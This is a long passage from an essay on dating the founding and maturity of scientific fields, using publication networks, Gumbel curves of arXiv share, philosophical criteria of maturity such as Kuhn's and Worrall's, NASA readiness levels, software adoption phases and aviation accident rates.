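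Recent studies of two established fields find different levels of maturity. *The Evolution of the Peridynamics Community in Its First Quarter Century* (2026) covers research on a theory of how materials deform and crack. The number of authors has tripled since 2019, but the largest cluster holds only about half of them and the distances between authors are still growing. This is typical of the branching stage in Citron and Way's scheme. For transportation research, *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) reports that the largest cluster grew from 3.4% of authors in 1975 to 67.4% in 2025, and concludes that the field has crossed the threshold of a mature community. The paper also attributes part of the recent growth to machine-learning collaborations that connected isolated groups, so some of the apparent maturing may have come from outside the field.

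Another approach is to look at what researchers cite. Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, linked two papers whenever a third cited both, then calculated the network's modularity, which measures how sharply it divides into separate groups. They expected modularity to fall when a new area forms, because its researchers start citing work from groups that had little contact before. To check that a fall did not depend on a few papers, they resampled the papers in each three-year window a thousand times.

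Nakajima and colleagues found that modularity fell in all three areas they studied. In superstring theory the fall matched the burst of progress in the mid-1980s that physicists call the first superstring revolution, which Bettencourt and Kaiser had marked at 1984 in their co-authorship data. The agreement is encouraging, since the two methods use different information. In graph representation learning, a branch of machine learning, modularity rose again from 2022, and Nakajima and colleagues think the area was dividing into specialities. They did not test a failed field and claim only that the method can describe in retrospect how an area formed.

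Researchers have also used new journals to date fields. *Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings* (2025) identified AIDS research in the 1980s and fractals in the 1990s from clusters of similar new journals, but this dates a topic only to the decade.

### The curve of a field's rise and fall

*Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) measures publishing activity in a field by its share of all the arXiv papers posted each year. It uses 1,456,403 papers posted up to 2018 and treats each of the archive's 175 subject tags as a field. The archive was doubling in size about every six years, so a simple count of papers would have made nearly any field appear to be booming.

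They then fitted a Gumbel curve, which rises quickly and declines slowly:

G(t) = (1/β) · e^(−(t−α)/β) · e^(−e^(−(t−α)/β))

Here t is the number of years since the field's first paper, α is the year of the peak and β sets how stretched out the curve is. (This α is unrelated to the exponent in the network method.) Subtracting α from the year and dividing by β puts every field on the same curve, so a small, short-lived field can be compared with a large, slow one. The curve was a good fit for 66 of the 72 fields analysed.

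Singh and colleagues divided the curve into five stages at the points where 2.5%, 16%, 50% and 84% of the area under it has accumulated. These cut-offs come from research on how innovations spread. The accumulated area is e^(−e^(−(t−α)/β)), and this formula gives the boundaries for any field. The table shows them for an imaginary field with β = 5, first with a peak in year 10 and then in year 15.

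| Stage | Part of the area under the curve | Years, if the peak is in year 10 | Years, if the peak is in year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | first 2.5% | 0 to 3.5 | 0 to 8.5 |
| Adoption | 2.5% to 16% | 3.5 to 7.0 | 8.5 to 12.0 |
| Peak | 16% to 50% | 7.0 to 11.8 | 12.0 to 16.8 |
| Early decay | 50% to 84% | 11.8 to 18.7 | 16.8 to 23.7 |
| Late decay | last 16% | after 18.7 | after 23.7 |

Papers from the creation stage had two authors on average, while those from late decay had 4.5. Papers from the adoption stage received the most citations. Singh and colleagues think this may be because they include the foundational work that attracts other researchers. If that is right, the adoption stage is a reasonable place to look for a founding paper.

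Nobody can tell when the adoption stage occurs until the curve is nearly complete. Suppose interest in the imaginary field seems to peak in year 10, and then a new wave moves the peak to year 15. Refitting the curve shifts year 8 from the peak stage to the creation stage, although nothing about year 8 has changed.

### What the records leave out

Singh and colleagues kept only fields with at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and at least three years of data on each side of the peak. Of the 175 fields, 72 passed, and the curve fitted 66 of those, or 38% of the total. Most fields a forecaster would ask about fail these conditions because they are young or still growing. AI alignment would almost certainly fail them too.

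Requiring a single peak also excludes fields that revive. *The zbMATH Open Knowledge Graph* (2026) shows that publications in mathematical logic rose markedly in the 1930s, the decade of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, then fell back and grew again from the 1970s. Someone fitting a curve in 1960 would have concluded that logic was in decline. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) describes AI research as a series of S-shaped curves, in which each breakthrough raises the limit on how many ideas the field can hold and starts a new cycle. If that is right, a peak in AI research shows only that one cycle has ended. Singh and colleagues suggest extending their method to several waves.

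Records also begin when the archive does. arXiv started in 1991, and its administrators, who decide which subject tags exist, introduced most of them in the early years. Combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, is centuries old and has the most papers of any mathematical field in the study, but its creation stage in this data is when mathematicians began posting their papers online. The same problem affects the finding that authors in the creation stage are usually early in their careers, because Singh and colleagues measured careers by arXiv papers. A professor who first posted there at 60 would count as a beginner.

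The network method has this problem too. *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations* notes that its database began in the 1990s, so people who had written together before then could appear unconnected. Part of the growth of the largest cluster came from the database recording existing collaborations for the first time.

A field can also "decay" while it grows, if decay means a falling share of an archive's papers. An archive that doubles every six years grows by about 12% a year, so a field that publishes 8% more papers every year loses share.

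Small numbers of papers or authors make early dates unreliable under either method. *The General Growth Tendency* tracked 37 well-known fields and reports that growth rates fluctuate at random while a field publishes fewer than about 50 papers a year. A date based on a network of 18 authors is even less reliable, because a single paper with nine authors could supply half of the network's members and 36 of its links.

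Researchers who try to spot new topics early have had limited success. *BackTrend* (2026) traced 25 mature machine-learning topics backwards and, for seven of them, found no early signal that it could certify. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) set its rule for success before any measurement. Under this rule, a topic succeeds if its yearly papers at least triple and reach 100 within three years of the forecast. About one topic in 70 succeeds, and that share halved between the forecasts made in 2017 and those made in 2022, so the base rate is unstable. The paper states that the rule measures growth in the literature and that a fashion could satisfy it.

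The size of the unit also matters. In *Paper Espresso* (2026), the median AI topic peaked eight months after it first appeared and lost half its share within another month. These topics, such as "world models", are far narrower than a subject tag, so their curves are weak evidence of how long a whole field takes to peak and decline.

### Quantum computing under both methods

Quantum computing is the most useful case for comparing the methods. Bettencourt and Kaiser's data include publications on it from 1967, but they say it had no unified conceptual framework before 1994–95 and its network did not become denser until then. The mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum method for factoring large numbers in 1994, and Bettencourt and Kaiser mark 1995 on their plot as the year of quantum algorithms. The community therefore probably formed in the mid-1990s or soon after, nearly three decades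 after the first of these publications. Citron and Way found a dense cluster for quantum computing in both archives, and it barely changed when they removed links after five years.

The rise-and-fall method gives no date for quantum computing. arXiv has no tag for it and files most of the work under quantum physics, so the fitted curve would describe a much older and larger field. A researcher could pick out the papers by keyword, but their share was almost certainly still growing in 2018, so the field would fail the requirement that its peak lie well inside the data.

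The mid-1990s date marks when a research community formed, before the field had a working result. When Shor published his method, nobody had a machine that could run it, and the first demonstrations of simpler algorithms, on two quantum bits, came in 1998. String theory is a stronger example. It has one of the highest exponents in the 2015 paper and more than 25,000 authors, but no experiment has confirmed it.

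Publication methods can also date a field's maturity, which may come long after its first papers. Lietz (2016), in *Scale-Free Identity*, analysed 25,760 articles on social networks published between 1916 and 2012 and concluded that the field became normal science only in 2002. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, instead traced more than 350 fields to the methods and tools that made them possible. This approach dates a field's trigger, which normally comes before there is a community to measure.

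The studies disagree on what the network transition marks. Bettencourt and Kaiser treat it as the point when a topic becomes a full-fledged field, while *Beyond coauthorship* treats it as a sign of maturity. For quantum computing, the mid-1990s would therefore be the founding date under the first interpretation and the date of maturity under the second. A forecaster who took the founding event from one study and the maturity criterion from the other would calculate a maturation time of zero.

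## What it can mean for a field to be mature

The year a field's scattered authors merge into one network can mark its founding or its maturity, depending on what "mature" means. Philosophers, engineers and forecasters have used the word in at least four ways. A field may count as mature because it would survive the loss of its founders, because its researchers share a theory that works, because outsiders can depend on its methods, or because most people who could use those methods already use them. A field can meet these conditions decades apart, and not always in that order.

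### Surviving without the founders

The clearest social criterion for maturity is that a field is self-sustaining, meaning it no longer depends on a particular small group of people or funders. Snodin and Kinniment judged this by three signs: people in the field can expect steady funding from varied sources, many research groups regularly apply for it, and the researchers share goals and basic knowledge and agree on the main problems. Self-sustaining fields are often also respectable, fairly large and able to get funding from several governments, but the definition doesn't require this.

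Snodin and Kinniment count quantum computing as a self-sustaining field by 1996, two years before anyone ran even a simple quantum algorithm. In 1993 a few theorists were working on quantum computers, apparently with money meant for basic physics, and Snodin and Kinniment judged that there was too little research and funding for the field to qualify. Shor published his factoring algorithm the next year. By 1996 parts of the US government had begun organising workshops and inviting research proposals, and experimenters had built the first quantum logic gate, a basic component of a quantum computer.

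Cultured meat was harder to judge. By 2010 it had a roadmap to large-scale manufacturing and a place on *Time* magazine's list of 50 breakthrough ideas of 2009, but the Dutch government, a major funder for many years, had recently cut its support. Snodin and Kinniment thought the field could still have faded away at that point. They judged it self-sustaining by 2013, when about 30 laboratories were working on it, the first start-ups had appeared, and Mark Post had served his cultured hamburger at a televised tasting. They made these judgments knowing that the field had survived. Someone in 2010 would have had only the roadmap, the publicity and the budget cut as evidence, and could reasonably have decided either way.

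A field can also lose this kind of maturity. Snodin and Kinniment's data on AI stop in 1974, when they already counted the field as self-sustaining. Governments in Britain and the United States were then starting the funding cuts that AI researchers later called the first AI winter. AI survived, but a maturity date marks only the first year a field qualifies.

The larger weakness of judging maturity by whether a field can support itself is that a field can do so for a long time without being right. Homeopathy is more than 200 years old. It has its own colleges and journals, and the Indian government pays for research on it, yet its remedies do no better than placebos.

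### Agreeing on a theory

Kuhn's criterion is more directly about the content of the research. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he describes a paradigm as an achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. He calls acquiring a paradigm a sign of a field's maturity.

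His best example is electricity. In the early eighteenth century, almost every important experimenter had a different view of what electricity was. Some concentrated on attraction and on charging things by rubbing them, and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others took attraction and repulsion to be equally basic. Neither group could explain much about conduction. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid, which explained conduction but left many attractions and repulsions unexplained. In the 1740s, some members of this group tried to bottle the fluid and produced the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's theory explained the jar and nearly all the other known effects, and most of the next generation adopted it. They could then stop arguing about fundamentals, build specialised equipment and study particular effects in detail.

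A field meets this criterion when a particular kind of argument ends. The theory that ends it doesn't have to be complete or true. Franklin's theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Newton's *Opticks* (1704) gave students of light their first paradigm, in which light consists of particles, but physicists dropped it for waves in the early nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn held that science gets better at solving puzzles but denied that this brings it nearer to the truth.

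Some of the agreement also comes from redefining who belongs to the field. Kuhn notes that a profession ignores those who cling to an older view after a paradigm has won. Franklin claimed that his French rival Jean-Antoine Nollet lived to see himself become the last of his sect, except for one pupil. So a survey of a field's current members will overstate how many people the theory convinced.

Kuhn's criterion is hard to use for calculating maturation times. He says that mathematics and astronomy got their first paradigms in prehistory, so they have no usable maturity date. Biochemistry formed from specialties that were already mature, so its maturation time would be close to zero. He admits that attaching a single name, such as Newton's or Franklin's, to a long episode is an unfortunate simplification. New sciences have usually founded their specialist journals and societies when they first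 accepted a paradigm, but he makes an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet a social need, so a new journal in those fields is poor evidence of consensus.

### Predicting something new

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thought a science could be mature without such a consensus. In a 1970 essay he described science as a competition between research programmes. Each has a core of assumptions that its members protect and a surrounding belt of secondary assumptions that they revise when results go against them. A programme is progressive if the revisions lead to predictions of new facts, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only patch up failures. In a mature science the programme also guides its members to the next theory they need, whereas immature research proceeds by trial and error. Newton's programme is the standard example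 of a successful one. Edmond Halley used it to correctly predict that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758.

Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, which makes the label hard to use while a field is young. The English physician William Prout suggested in 1815 that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 seemed to contradict him, and for decades a reasonable judge could have concluded that the programme had failed. In the twentieth century, chemists learned that chlorine is a mixture of atoms of different weights, which explained the fraction.

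The question of maturity matters most in the debate over scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true. Realists argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Redhead explains in *Quests of a Realist*, a review of a book by the realist Stathis Psillos, that the crucial feature of mature sciences in this argument is that they make novel predictions and don't merely organise what people already know. In 1981 Larry Laudan replied to the miracle argument with a list of once-successful theories that scientists later abandoned, including phlogiston, caloric and the ether that supposedly carried light.

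A realist can answer that the theories on Laudan's list came from immature sciences. But if a science counts as mature only when its theories have lasted, the same answer is available for every failed theory, and no historical case could count against realism. That definition also makes forecasting impossible, since nobody could say whether a young field had matured until later scientists had judged it.

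John Worrall, another philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed a solution in 1989. He counted a science as mature once it contains theories that predict general types of phenomena which nobody built into them. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light meets this criterion. Siméon Poisson, who favoured the particle theory, worked out that if Fresnel were right there would be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc, which he thought absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. By Worrall's criterion, optics was therefore mature by 1819 at the latest. Physicists later gave up the ether that Fresnel's theory assumed, so "mature" can't simply mean "later proved right". Worrall concluded that only the mathematical structure of the theory survived.

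Under Kuhn's criterion, optics could have matured as early as 1704, up to 115 years sooner, even though both men were writing about the same kind of maturity.

The predicted facts can already be known. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's theory accounted for the shift in 1915, and this counts as a success in Worrall's sense because Einstein didn't adjust the theory to fit that figure. A forecaster therefore has to find out how a theory was put together, which takes much more work than looking up a date. The criterion also suits some sciences badly. Anatomy, for example, is mostly descriptive, but few people would call it immature for that reason.

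### Methods that outsiders can depend on

The practical criterion for maturity is reliable output, meaning methods that outsiders can use and that work at a stated success rate under stated conditions. Agreement among researchers is of little use to a patient or an airline passenger unless it leads to something that works.

A field can have practical success long before it has a good theory. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infecting people with cowpox protected them against smallpox, about a century before anyone identified a virus. Kuhn similarly observes that early researchers in the sciences took some of their less obvious facts from established crafts such as medicine, metallurgy and calendar making.

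NASA's technology readiness levels are the best-known way of grading practical maturity. NASA researchers conceived the scale in 1974 and formally defined seven levels in 1989. NASA later extended the scale to nine levels, which John Mankins described in a 1995 paper. The table applies the nine levels to an imaginary device that detects air leaking from a spacecraft by its sound.

| Level | What someone must have done | The imaginary leak detector |
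|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principle | A physicist reports that escaping gas makes ultrasound |
| 2 | Proposed a use for it | An engineer suggests listening for leaks |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the key function works | A microphone picks up a leak on a workbench |
| 4 | Made the basic components work together in a laboratory | Microphone and software locate a leak in a quiet room |
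| 5 | Made them work in a relevant environment | They locate a leak in a noisy vacuum chamber |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment | A near-complete unit works in a replica cabin |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in space | The prototype works aboard a space station |
| 8 | Finished the system and qualified it for flight | The final unit passes every flight test |
| 9 | Used the finished system successfully on a mission | Crews use it in flight |

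The technology readiness scale is useful because it ties each claim of maturity to a setting where the technology worked. Under NASA's guidance on reusing old equipment, the rating falls to level 5 if both the surrounding design and the environment have changed, and it stays there until engineers test the equipment again. A leak detector with years of service on a space station would therefore lose its level 9 rating in a redesigned cabin on Mars.

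Readiness levels still do not meet the full practical criterion. Level 9 includes no success rate, so a device that has worked on one mission can have the same rating as one that has worked on a hundred. A device's operators may also be the people who built it. The scale rates a single device, so a forecaster would still have to decide how many of a field's devices must reach level 9 before the field counts as mature.

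One could judge a whole field's maturity by how often outsiders have tried its results. Shaw (2002), in *What makes good research in software engineering?*, classified the 40 papers that the field's main conference had accepted that year by the evidence in their submitted abstracts. In 14, someone other than the author had put the result to real use. Another 15 relied on a worked example, 10 on analysis and 1 on persuasion. So about a third of the papers had the kind of evidence that the practical criterion needs, 34 years after a NATO conference introduced the term "software engineering". The count comes from one conference and one person's reading, but anyone could repeat it for another field or year and see whether the share rises.

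### How many people have taken it up

A method can work and still go unused, so engineers who study the spread of technology often count users. *Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985) did this for software at a time when the US Defense Department worried that new methods were spreading too slowly. It divided a technology's progress into six phases, and *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) describes the events that separate them.

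| Phase | What people do | What marks its start |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Explore ideas and frame the questions | No clear event |
| 2. Concept formulation | Form a community and solve parts of the problem | A key idea or a clear statement of the problem |
| 3. Development and extension | Try the technology out and generalise it | A clear solution, in a paper or a demonstration |
| 4. Internal enhancement and exploration | Use it on real problems and write training materials | A version that people can use |
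| 5. External enhancement and exploration | Do the same with a wider group | Use outside the group that developed it |
| 6. Popularisation | Sell and support it | Substantial evidence of its value |

The last phase has two milestones, reached when the technology has spread to 40% and then 70% of the community.

Pfleeger (1999), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, reports that technologies took an average of 17 years to go from concept formulation to the point where popularisation could begin, with a range of 11 to 23 years. Once a technology had been through development, it took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available. These 7.5 years are probably the last part of the 17, not an addition to them. Shaw reads the same data as giving about 10 years to concept formulation and development, which is close to the 9.5 years left when 7.5 is subtracted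 from 17.

This 17-year period is unrelated to the 17 years that people quote for medical research. It also ends too early for a forecaster who cares about use, because a technology that is ready for popularisation hasn't yet reached even the 40% milestone.

Locklear counts the 23 years of the longest case from a different start, basic research. The difference could be large, and Shaw warns that the start of basic research is very difficult to identify.

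Only 6 of the 14 technologies in Locklear's summary had reached popularisation by 1985. If the average of 17 years covers just those six, it leaves out the slower ones and is probably too low. Redwine and Riddle thought they had too few cases to say how a technology normally matures, and they doubted that anyone could predict one technology's timeline from those of others.

Pfleeger criticized what Redwine and Riddle counted as technologies. Their list included Unix (an operating system), structured programming (a way of writing programs) and knowledge-based systems (then a large part of AI). Some were specific products and others were whole areas, and she wanted future studies to group them by size and effect. Redwine and Riddle's own observations support her criticism. The major areas took a long time because several parts had to mature first, while single concepts matured quickly but then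 spread slowly beyond technical specialists. An average over both therefore depends on how many of each the study includes.

One of the six successes was a US Air Force regulation on buying software. A regulation spreads because an authority requires it, so its wide use is little evidence of whether it helped. Pfleeger gives other cases in which adoption came before evidence. Many companies adopted the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for rating software organisations, well before anyone began measuring its effects. The British Ministry of Defence required formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking programs) in safety-critical systems when there was little evidence of how much they helped. Other organisations bought programming tools that later disappeared from the market.

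Pfleeger also questions the percentages, because not everyone in a community has a use for every technology. Suppose 500 of 1,000 developers could benefit from a tool and 350 of them use it. The tool has reached 35% of the community, which misses even the lower milestone, but 70% of its possible users, which meets the higher one. A tool that suits only 300 of the 1,000 could never reach 40% of the community. Pfleeger counts only the suitable audience, though she grants that this audience isn't easy to identify.

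Applying the phases to a new case raises the problem of the starting point again. *The Golden Age of Software Architecture* (Shaw and Clements, 2006) applies them to software architecture, the study of how to organise large programs. It dates basic research to 1985–1993, concept formulation to 1992–1996 and popularisation from 2000 onwards, and concludes that the field matured "pretty much right on schedule". The usual 15 to 20 years is measured from concept formulation to popularisation, which took only 8 years here, less than the fastest case in the original study. Measured from basic research, the field took 15 years, and it took much longer if the early work of the 1960s and 1970s counts.

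Shaw and Clements relied on signs such as published standards, undergraduate courses, more than 50 books and the job title "software architect", rather than measuring what share of developers had adopted software architecture. These signs are easier to find than user counts, and they make sense as evidence that a field has spread. But one of their signs would worry a follower of Kuhn, because practitioners in 24 countries had submitted more than 156 definitions when invited to define "software architecture".

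### Mature by one criterion and immature by another

Applying all four criteria to the same fields gives very different answers.

| Field and year | Survives without its founders | Shares a working theory | Outsiders can depend on its methods | Widely adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccination, 1810 | Yes, several governments promoted it | No | Mostly, though protection faded with time | Yes, in parts of Europe |
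| Quantum computing, 1996 | Yes | Yes, since about 1994–95 | No | No |
| Software architecture, 2006 | Yes | Doubtful, given the many definitions | Partly | Yes, judging by courses and job titles |
| String theory, 2026 | Yes | Yes for Kuhn, no for Worrall | No methods for outsiders | Does not apply |
| Fusion power, 2026 | Yes | Largely | No | No |

String theory splits the intellectual family in two. Its researchers share a framework, as Kuhn's criterion requires, but without experimental confirmation it fails Worrall's.

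Fusion power has the widest gap between social and practical maturity. It is one of Snodin and Kinniment's eight self-sustaining fields, and governments have paid for it for decades. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser light to a fuel capsule and obtained 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. That was a milestone, but the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. As of October 2026, there is no commercial fusion plant.

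Fusion counts as a success in the data behind the 18-year median for becoming self-sustaining, but would count as unfinished in any study of working power plants. The same data include RNA vaccines, which had an authorised product by 2020. Using the median to predict when a young field will produce something dependable treats these two cases as alike. A funder might use it to estimate how long a field is likely to need special support, but a regulator deciding whether to trust a field's methods needs the practical criterion and a success rate.

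## Setting the level of reliability that counts

A forecaster can look up a success rate only after deciding what counts as success. Air travel might count as reliable once an aircraft got off the ground, once airlines sold tickets every day, or once they knew roughly how many crashes to expect the next year, and these achievements came decades apart.

### Six things to fix

Finding a date from the record requires a decision on each row of this table. The last column gives one possible criterion for airline flight.

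| What to fix | The question | Airline flight |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What must the method do? | Carry people or cargo between airports |
| Failure rate | What counts as failure, and how often may it happen? | Fewer than one fatal accident per million departures |
| Operating conditions | Where and when must it work? | On every route and in all weather in which the rules allow flying |
| Users | Who must be able to make it work? | Ordinary licensed crews |
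| Checker | Who counts the failures? | Investigators who neither build nor fly the aircraft |
| Duration | For how long must the rate hold? | On average over ten years |

The definition of failure can matter as much as the rate. US airlines had six fatal accidents in 2001, which the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* converts to 0.55 per million departures. Airlines for America's *Safety Record of U.S. Air Carriers* also lists six but gives a rate of 0.19, which fits a count of two. That rate probably excludes the four aircraft that terrorists hijacked on 11 September. Excluding them makes sense for judging aircraft and crews, but less sense for judging the risk to passengers.

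The duration matters most when failures are rare. Concorde entered service in 1976 and flew for 24 years without a fatal accident. When one crashed near Paris in July 2000, the fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights, so that one crash raised its fatal accident rate from zero to more than 10 per million flights. If a method fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of no failures in *n* uses is about e^(−*pn*), which drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* uses without failure, one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For Concorde that limit was above 30 per million, so its record before the crash had never ruled out a rate of 10 per million.

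Combining several years of data narrows the uncertainty. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Air Carrier Fatality and Injury Rates* reports 7 fatal accidents in 10.6 million flights for one group, a rate of 0.66 per million with an error range of 0.45 to 0.97. For another group, it reports 27 in 57 million flights, a rate of 0.47 per million with a range of 0.39 to 0.57.

### From a first demonstration to a known failure rate

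Orville Wright's first flight, on 17 December 1903, lasted 12 seconds. The brothers made three more flights that day before a gust of wind wrecked the aircraft. A first demonstration shows that something can work for its inventors, in conditions they chose.

A useful product followed in 1909, when the US Army bought a Wright aircraft. The first scheduled airline to use aeroplanes opened in 1914 and carried one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay for about four months. Routine use took much longer. AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* dates it to the late 1920s and the 1930s, when the industry was still working out its rules.

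A predictable failure rate came later still. In *2012 the safest year ever for air travel again*, the aviation safety analyst Paul Hayes put the worldwide rate for 2012 at one death per 9.9 million passengers but thought it a fluke. He estimated the underlying rate at one in 6 million and expected airlines to become about twice as safe every ten years, which implies about one in 12 million by 2023. Cirium's *Flying safer than ever* gives an average of one in 27 million for 2020 to 2024. Hayes had decades of data and correctly predicted that flying would become safer, but the death rate his forecast implied was more than twice the actual one.

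The gaps between these milestones are long partly because fixing one cause of failure exposes the next. According to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), the industry first concentrated on the aircraft, then turned to how crews work together in the 1970s and to how airlines manage safety in the 1990s. Fixes also spread slowly. Fly-by-wire controls, which stop pilots from exceeding an aircraft's limits, entered airline service in 1988, and in 2025 jets of that generation made 59% of flights.

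Measuring rare failures also requires heavy use. Airbus counts 1.8 million jet flights in 1965. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the fatal accident rate is below 0.1 per million flights takes 30 million flights without a fatal accident, or nearly 17 years of flying at the 1965 level. Heavy use in turn depends on reasonable safety. Hayes describes a secret 1943 report in which the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright warned that, at the accident rates of the 1930s, crashes would eventually limit the growth of air travel.

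### Powered flight since 1903

The times given here run from 1903, the year of a working demonstration. The origin-year rule would start earlier and make them all longer, because inventors had been trying to build powered aircraft for decades before then.

The thresholds are 10, 1 and 0.1 fatal accidents per million departures. At 2025's traffic of about 35 million jet flights, that would be roughly 350, 35 and 3.5 fatal accidents a year.

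Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), one of the standard series, starts in 1959 and covers larger jets, except those built in the Soviet Union, its successor states and China. It gives yearly rates only in a chart whose scale runs to 50, which is far too coarse to show when a line crosses 1 or 0.1. The US government's table has usable numbers, but only for US airlines, and it lists departures only from 1980. Our World in Data's *Fatal airliner accidents per million commercial flights* (2024) covers the world and includes smaller airliners, but starts in 1970. Dating all three thresholds therefore requires combining sources.

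**Below 10.** Boeing's series starts too late to show when aviation as a whole fell below 10 per million. AviationPros' *Global Air Travel Last Year* gives a rate of 40 per million for 1959, read from Boeing's chart. By the late 1960s, Airbus' ten-year average for the first jets was 4 or less, so jets fell below 10 during the 1960s. The 1959 figure is based on few flights and may include accidents by crews learning to fly jets, since Boeing counts training flights. Time (1960) reported no fatal accidents on US airlines' scheduled jets in 1959.

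Airlines flying propeller aircraft had already passed this threshold, at some point between the late 1930s and 1952. Hayes puts the world passenger death rate in the late 1930s at about one per 10,000 carried, or 100 per million journeys. If the aircraft that crashed were about as full as the others, the accident rate must have been above 10 per million departures, unless the average journey involved ten or more take-offs. By 1952 the rate was 3.5 fatal accidents per million flight hours, according to figures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, the UN's aviation agency) in The Press' *The Fatality Rate* (1960). That is below 10 per million departures if the average flight lasted less than 2.9 hours, as it almost certainly did.

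US airlines were already below the threshold of 1 fatal accident per million departures in 1980, when the government's departure figures begin, with a rate of 0.18. The same table has flight hours from 1965, and the average flight in 1980 lasted 1.29 hours. Assuming the same average length in earlier years gives a rate of about 1.6 in 1970 and 0.7 in 1975. The rate later rose back above the threshold, to 1.11 in 1985.

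The first listed year with a rate below 0.1 is 1998, at 0.09. US airlines had one fatal accident that year, the same as in 1993, when the rate was 0.12. The rate was lower in 1998 only because there were more flights. Part of that growth came from a change in classification. In March 1997 regulators moved many small commuter aircraft into the category that the table covers, and departures rose from 8.2 million in 1996 to 10.3 million in 1997. With 1996's traffic, the 1998 rate would also have been 0.12.

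For jets worldwide, Airbus' *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025) reports no fatal accidents in 2023, followed by four in 2024.

| Threshold per million departures | Flights covered | First year below it | Years after 1903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Airlines worldwide | Between the late 1930s and 1952 (estimate) | About 35 to 49 |
| 10 | Jets worldwide | 1960s | 57 to 66 |
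| 1 | US airlines | Between 1971 and 1975 (estimate) | 68 to 72 |
| 1 | Jets worldwide | 2005 at the latest | At most 102 |
| 0.1 | US airlines | 1998 | 95 |
| 0.1 | Jets worldwide | 2023 at the latest | At most 120 |

These dates mark when the rate first fell below each threshold, and requiring it to stay there for a set period changes them. The example criterion is fewer than one fatal accident per million departures over ten years. The first decade without missing years in the US table is 1990 to 1999, when the average was 0.38, so US airlines met the criterion by 1999 at the latest, 96 years after the first flight. The same rule gives no date for a threshold of 0.1. US airlines averaged 0.20 from 2001 to 2010, including hijackings. Boeing counts 31 fatal jet accidents worldwide from 2016 to 2025, so an average below 0.1 would have required more than 31 million departures a year. Jets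 made 33.1 million in 2025, but the decade includes the pandemic, so the average is probably slightly above the threshold.

### What certification adds

A regulator must certify the design of a new airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. The United States has issued such certificates since 1927, but the early ones did not set a failure rate. Under US guidance since the 1980s, a system failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

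European guidance bases the number on past accident rates. There was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. A large aircraft might have around 100 different system failures that could destroy it. Dividing the limit of one per ten million hours equally among those failures allows each to occur once per billion hours.

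Nobody could directly test whether a system meets the permitted rate of one failure per billion flight hours. By Boeing's count, western-built jets have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959, so a failure at that rate would have happened about twice. Manufacturers instead test parts and combine the results. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and one bird strike or maintenance error can disable both systems.

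The regulator keeps checking engine reliability after certification. Twin-engined airliners may fly up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport only while their engines average no more than about one in-flight shutdown per 50,000 hours. On a ten-hour flight, the chance that either engine stops is then 2 × 10 / 50,000, or 1 in 2,500. The chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is 3 / 50,000. Again assuming independence, both engines would stop on about 1 in 42 million flights. If shutdowns become more frequent, the regulator can cut the permitted distance.

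Stating a failure rate in advance is stronger evidence of maturity than a good record. Concorde's clean record was compatible with a high accident rate, whereas everyone will notice if a field's stated rate is wrong. The field also has to understand why its methods fail, because the rate covers designs that have no record yet.

Certification is weaker evidence of reliability when the checker isn't independent. US regulators left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor's reading, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. By Boeing's own figures, the MAX still has 0.27 fatal hull losses (accidents that destroy the aircraft) per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the previous 737 generation. Aviation is held to its claims in the sense that regulators grounded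 the MAX, though the US regulator did so only after the second crash.

If maturity means having a numerical failure rate that a regulator can enforce, powered flight matured in the 1980s, roughly 80 years after 1903.

### How the date goes wrong

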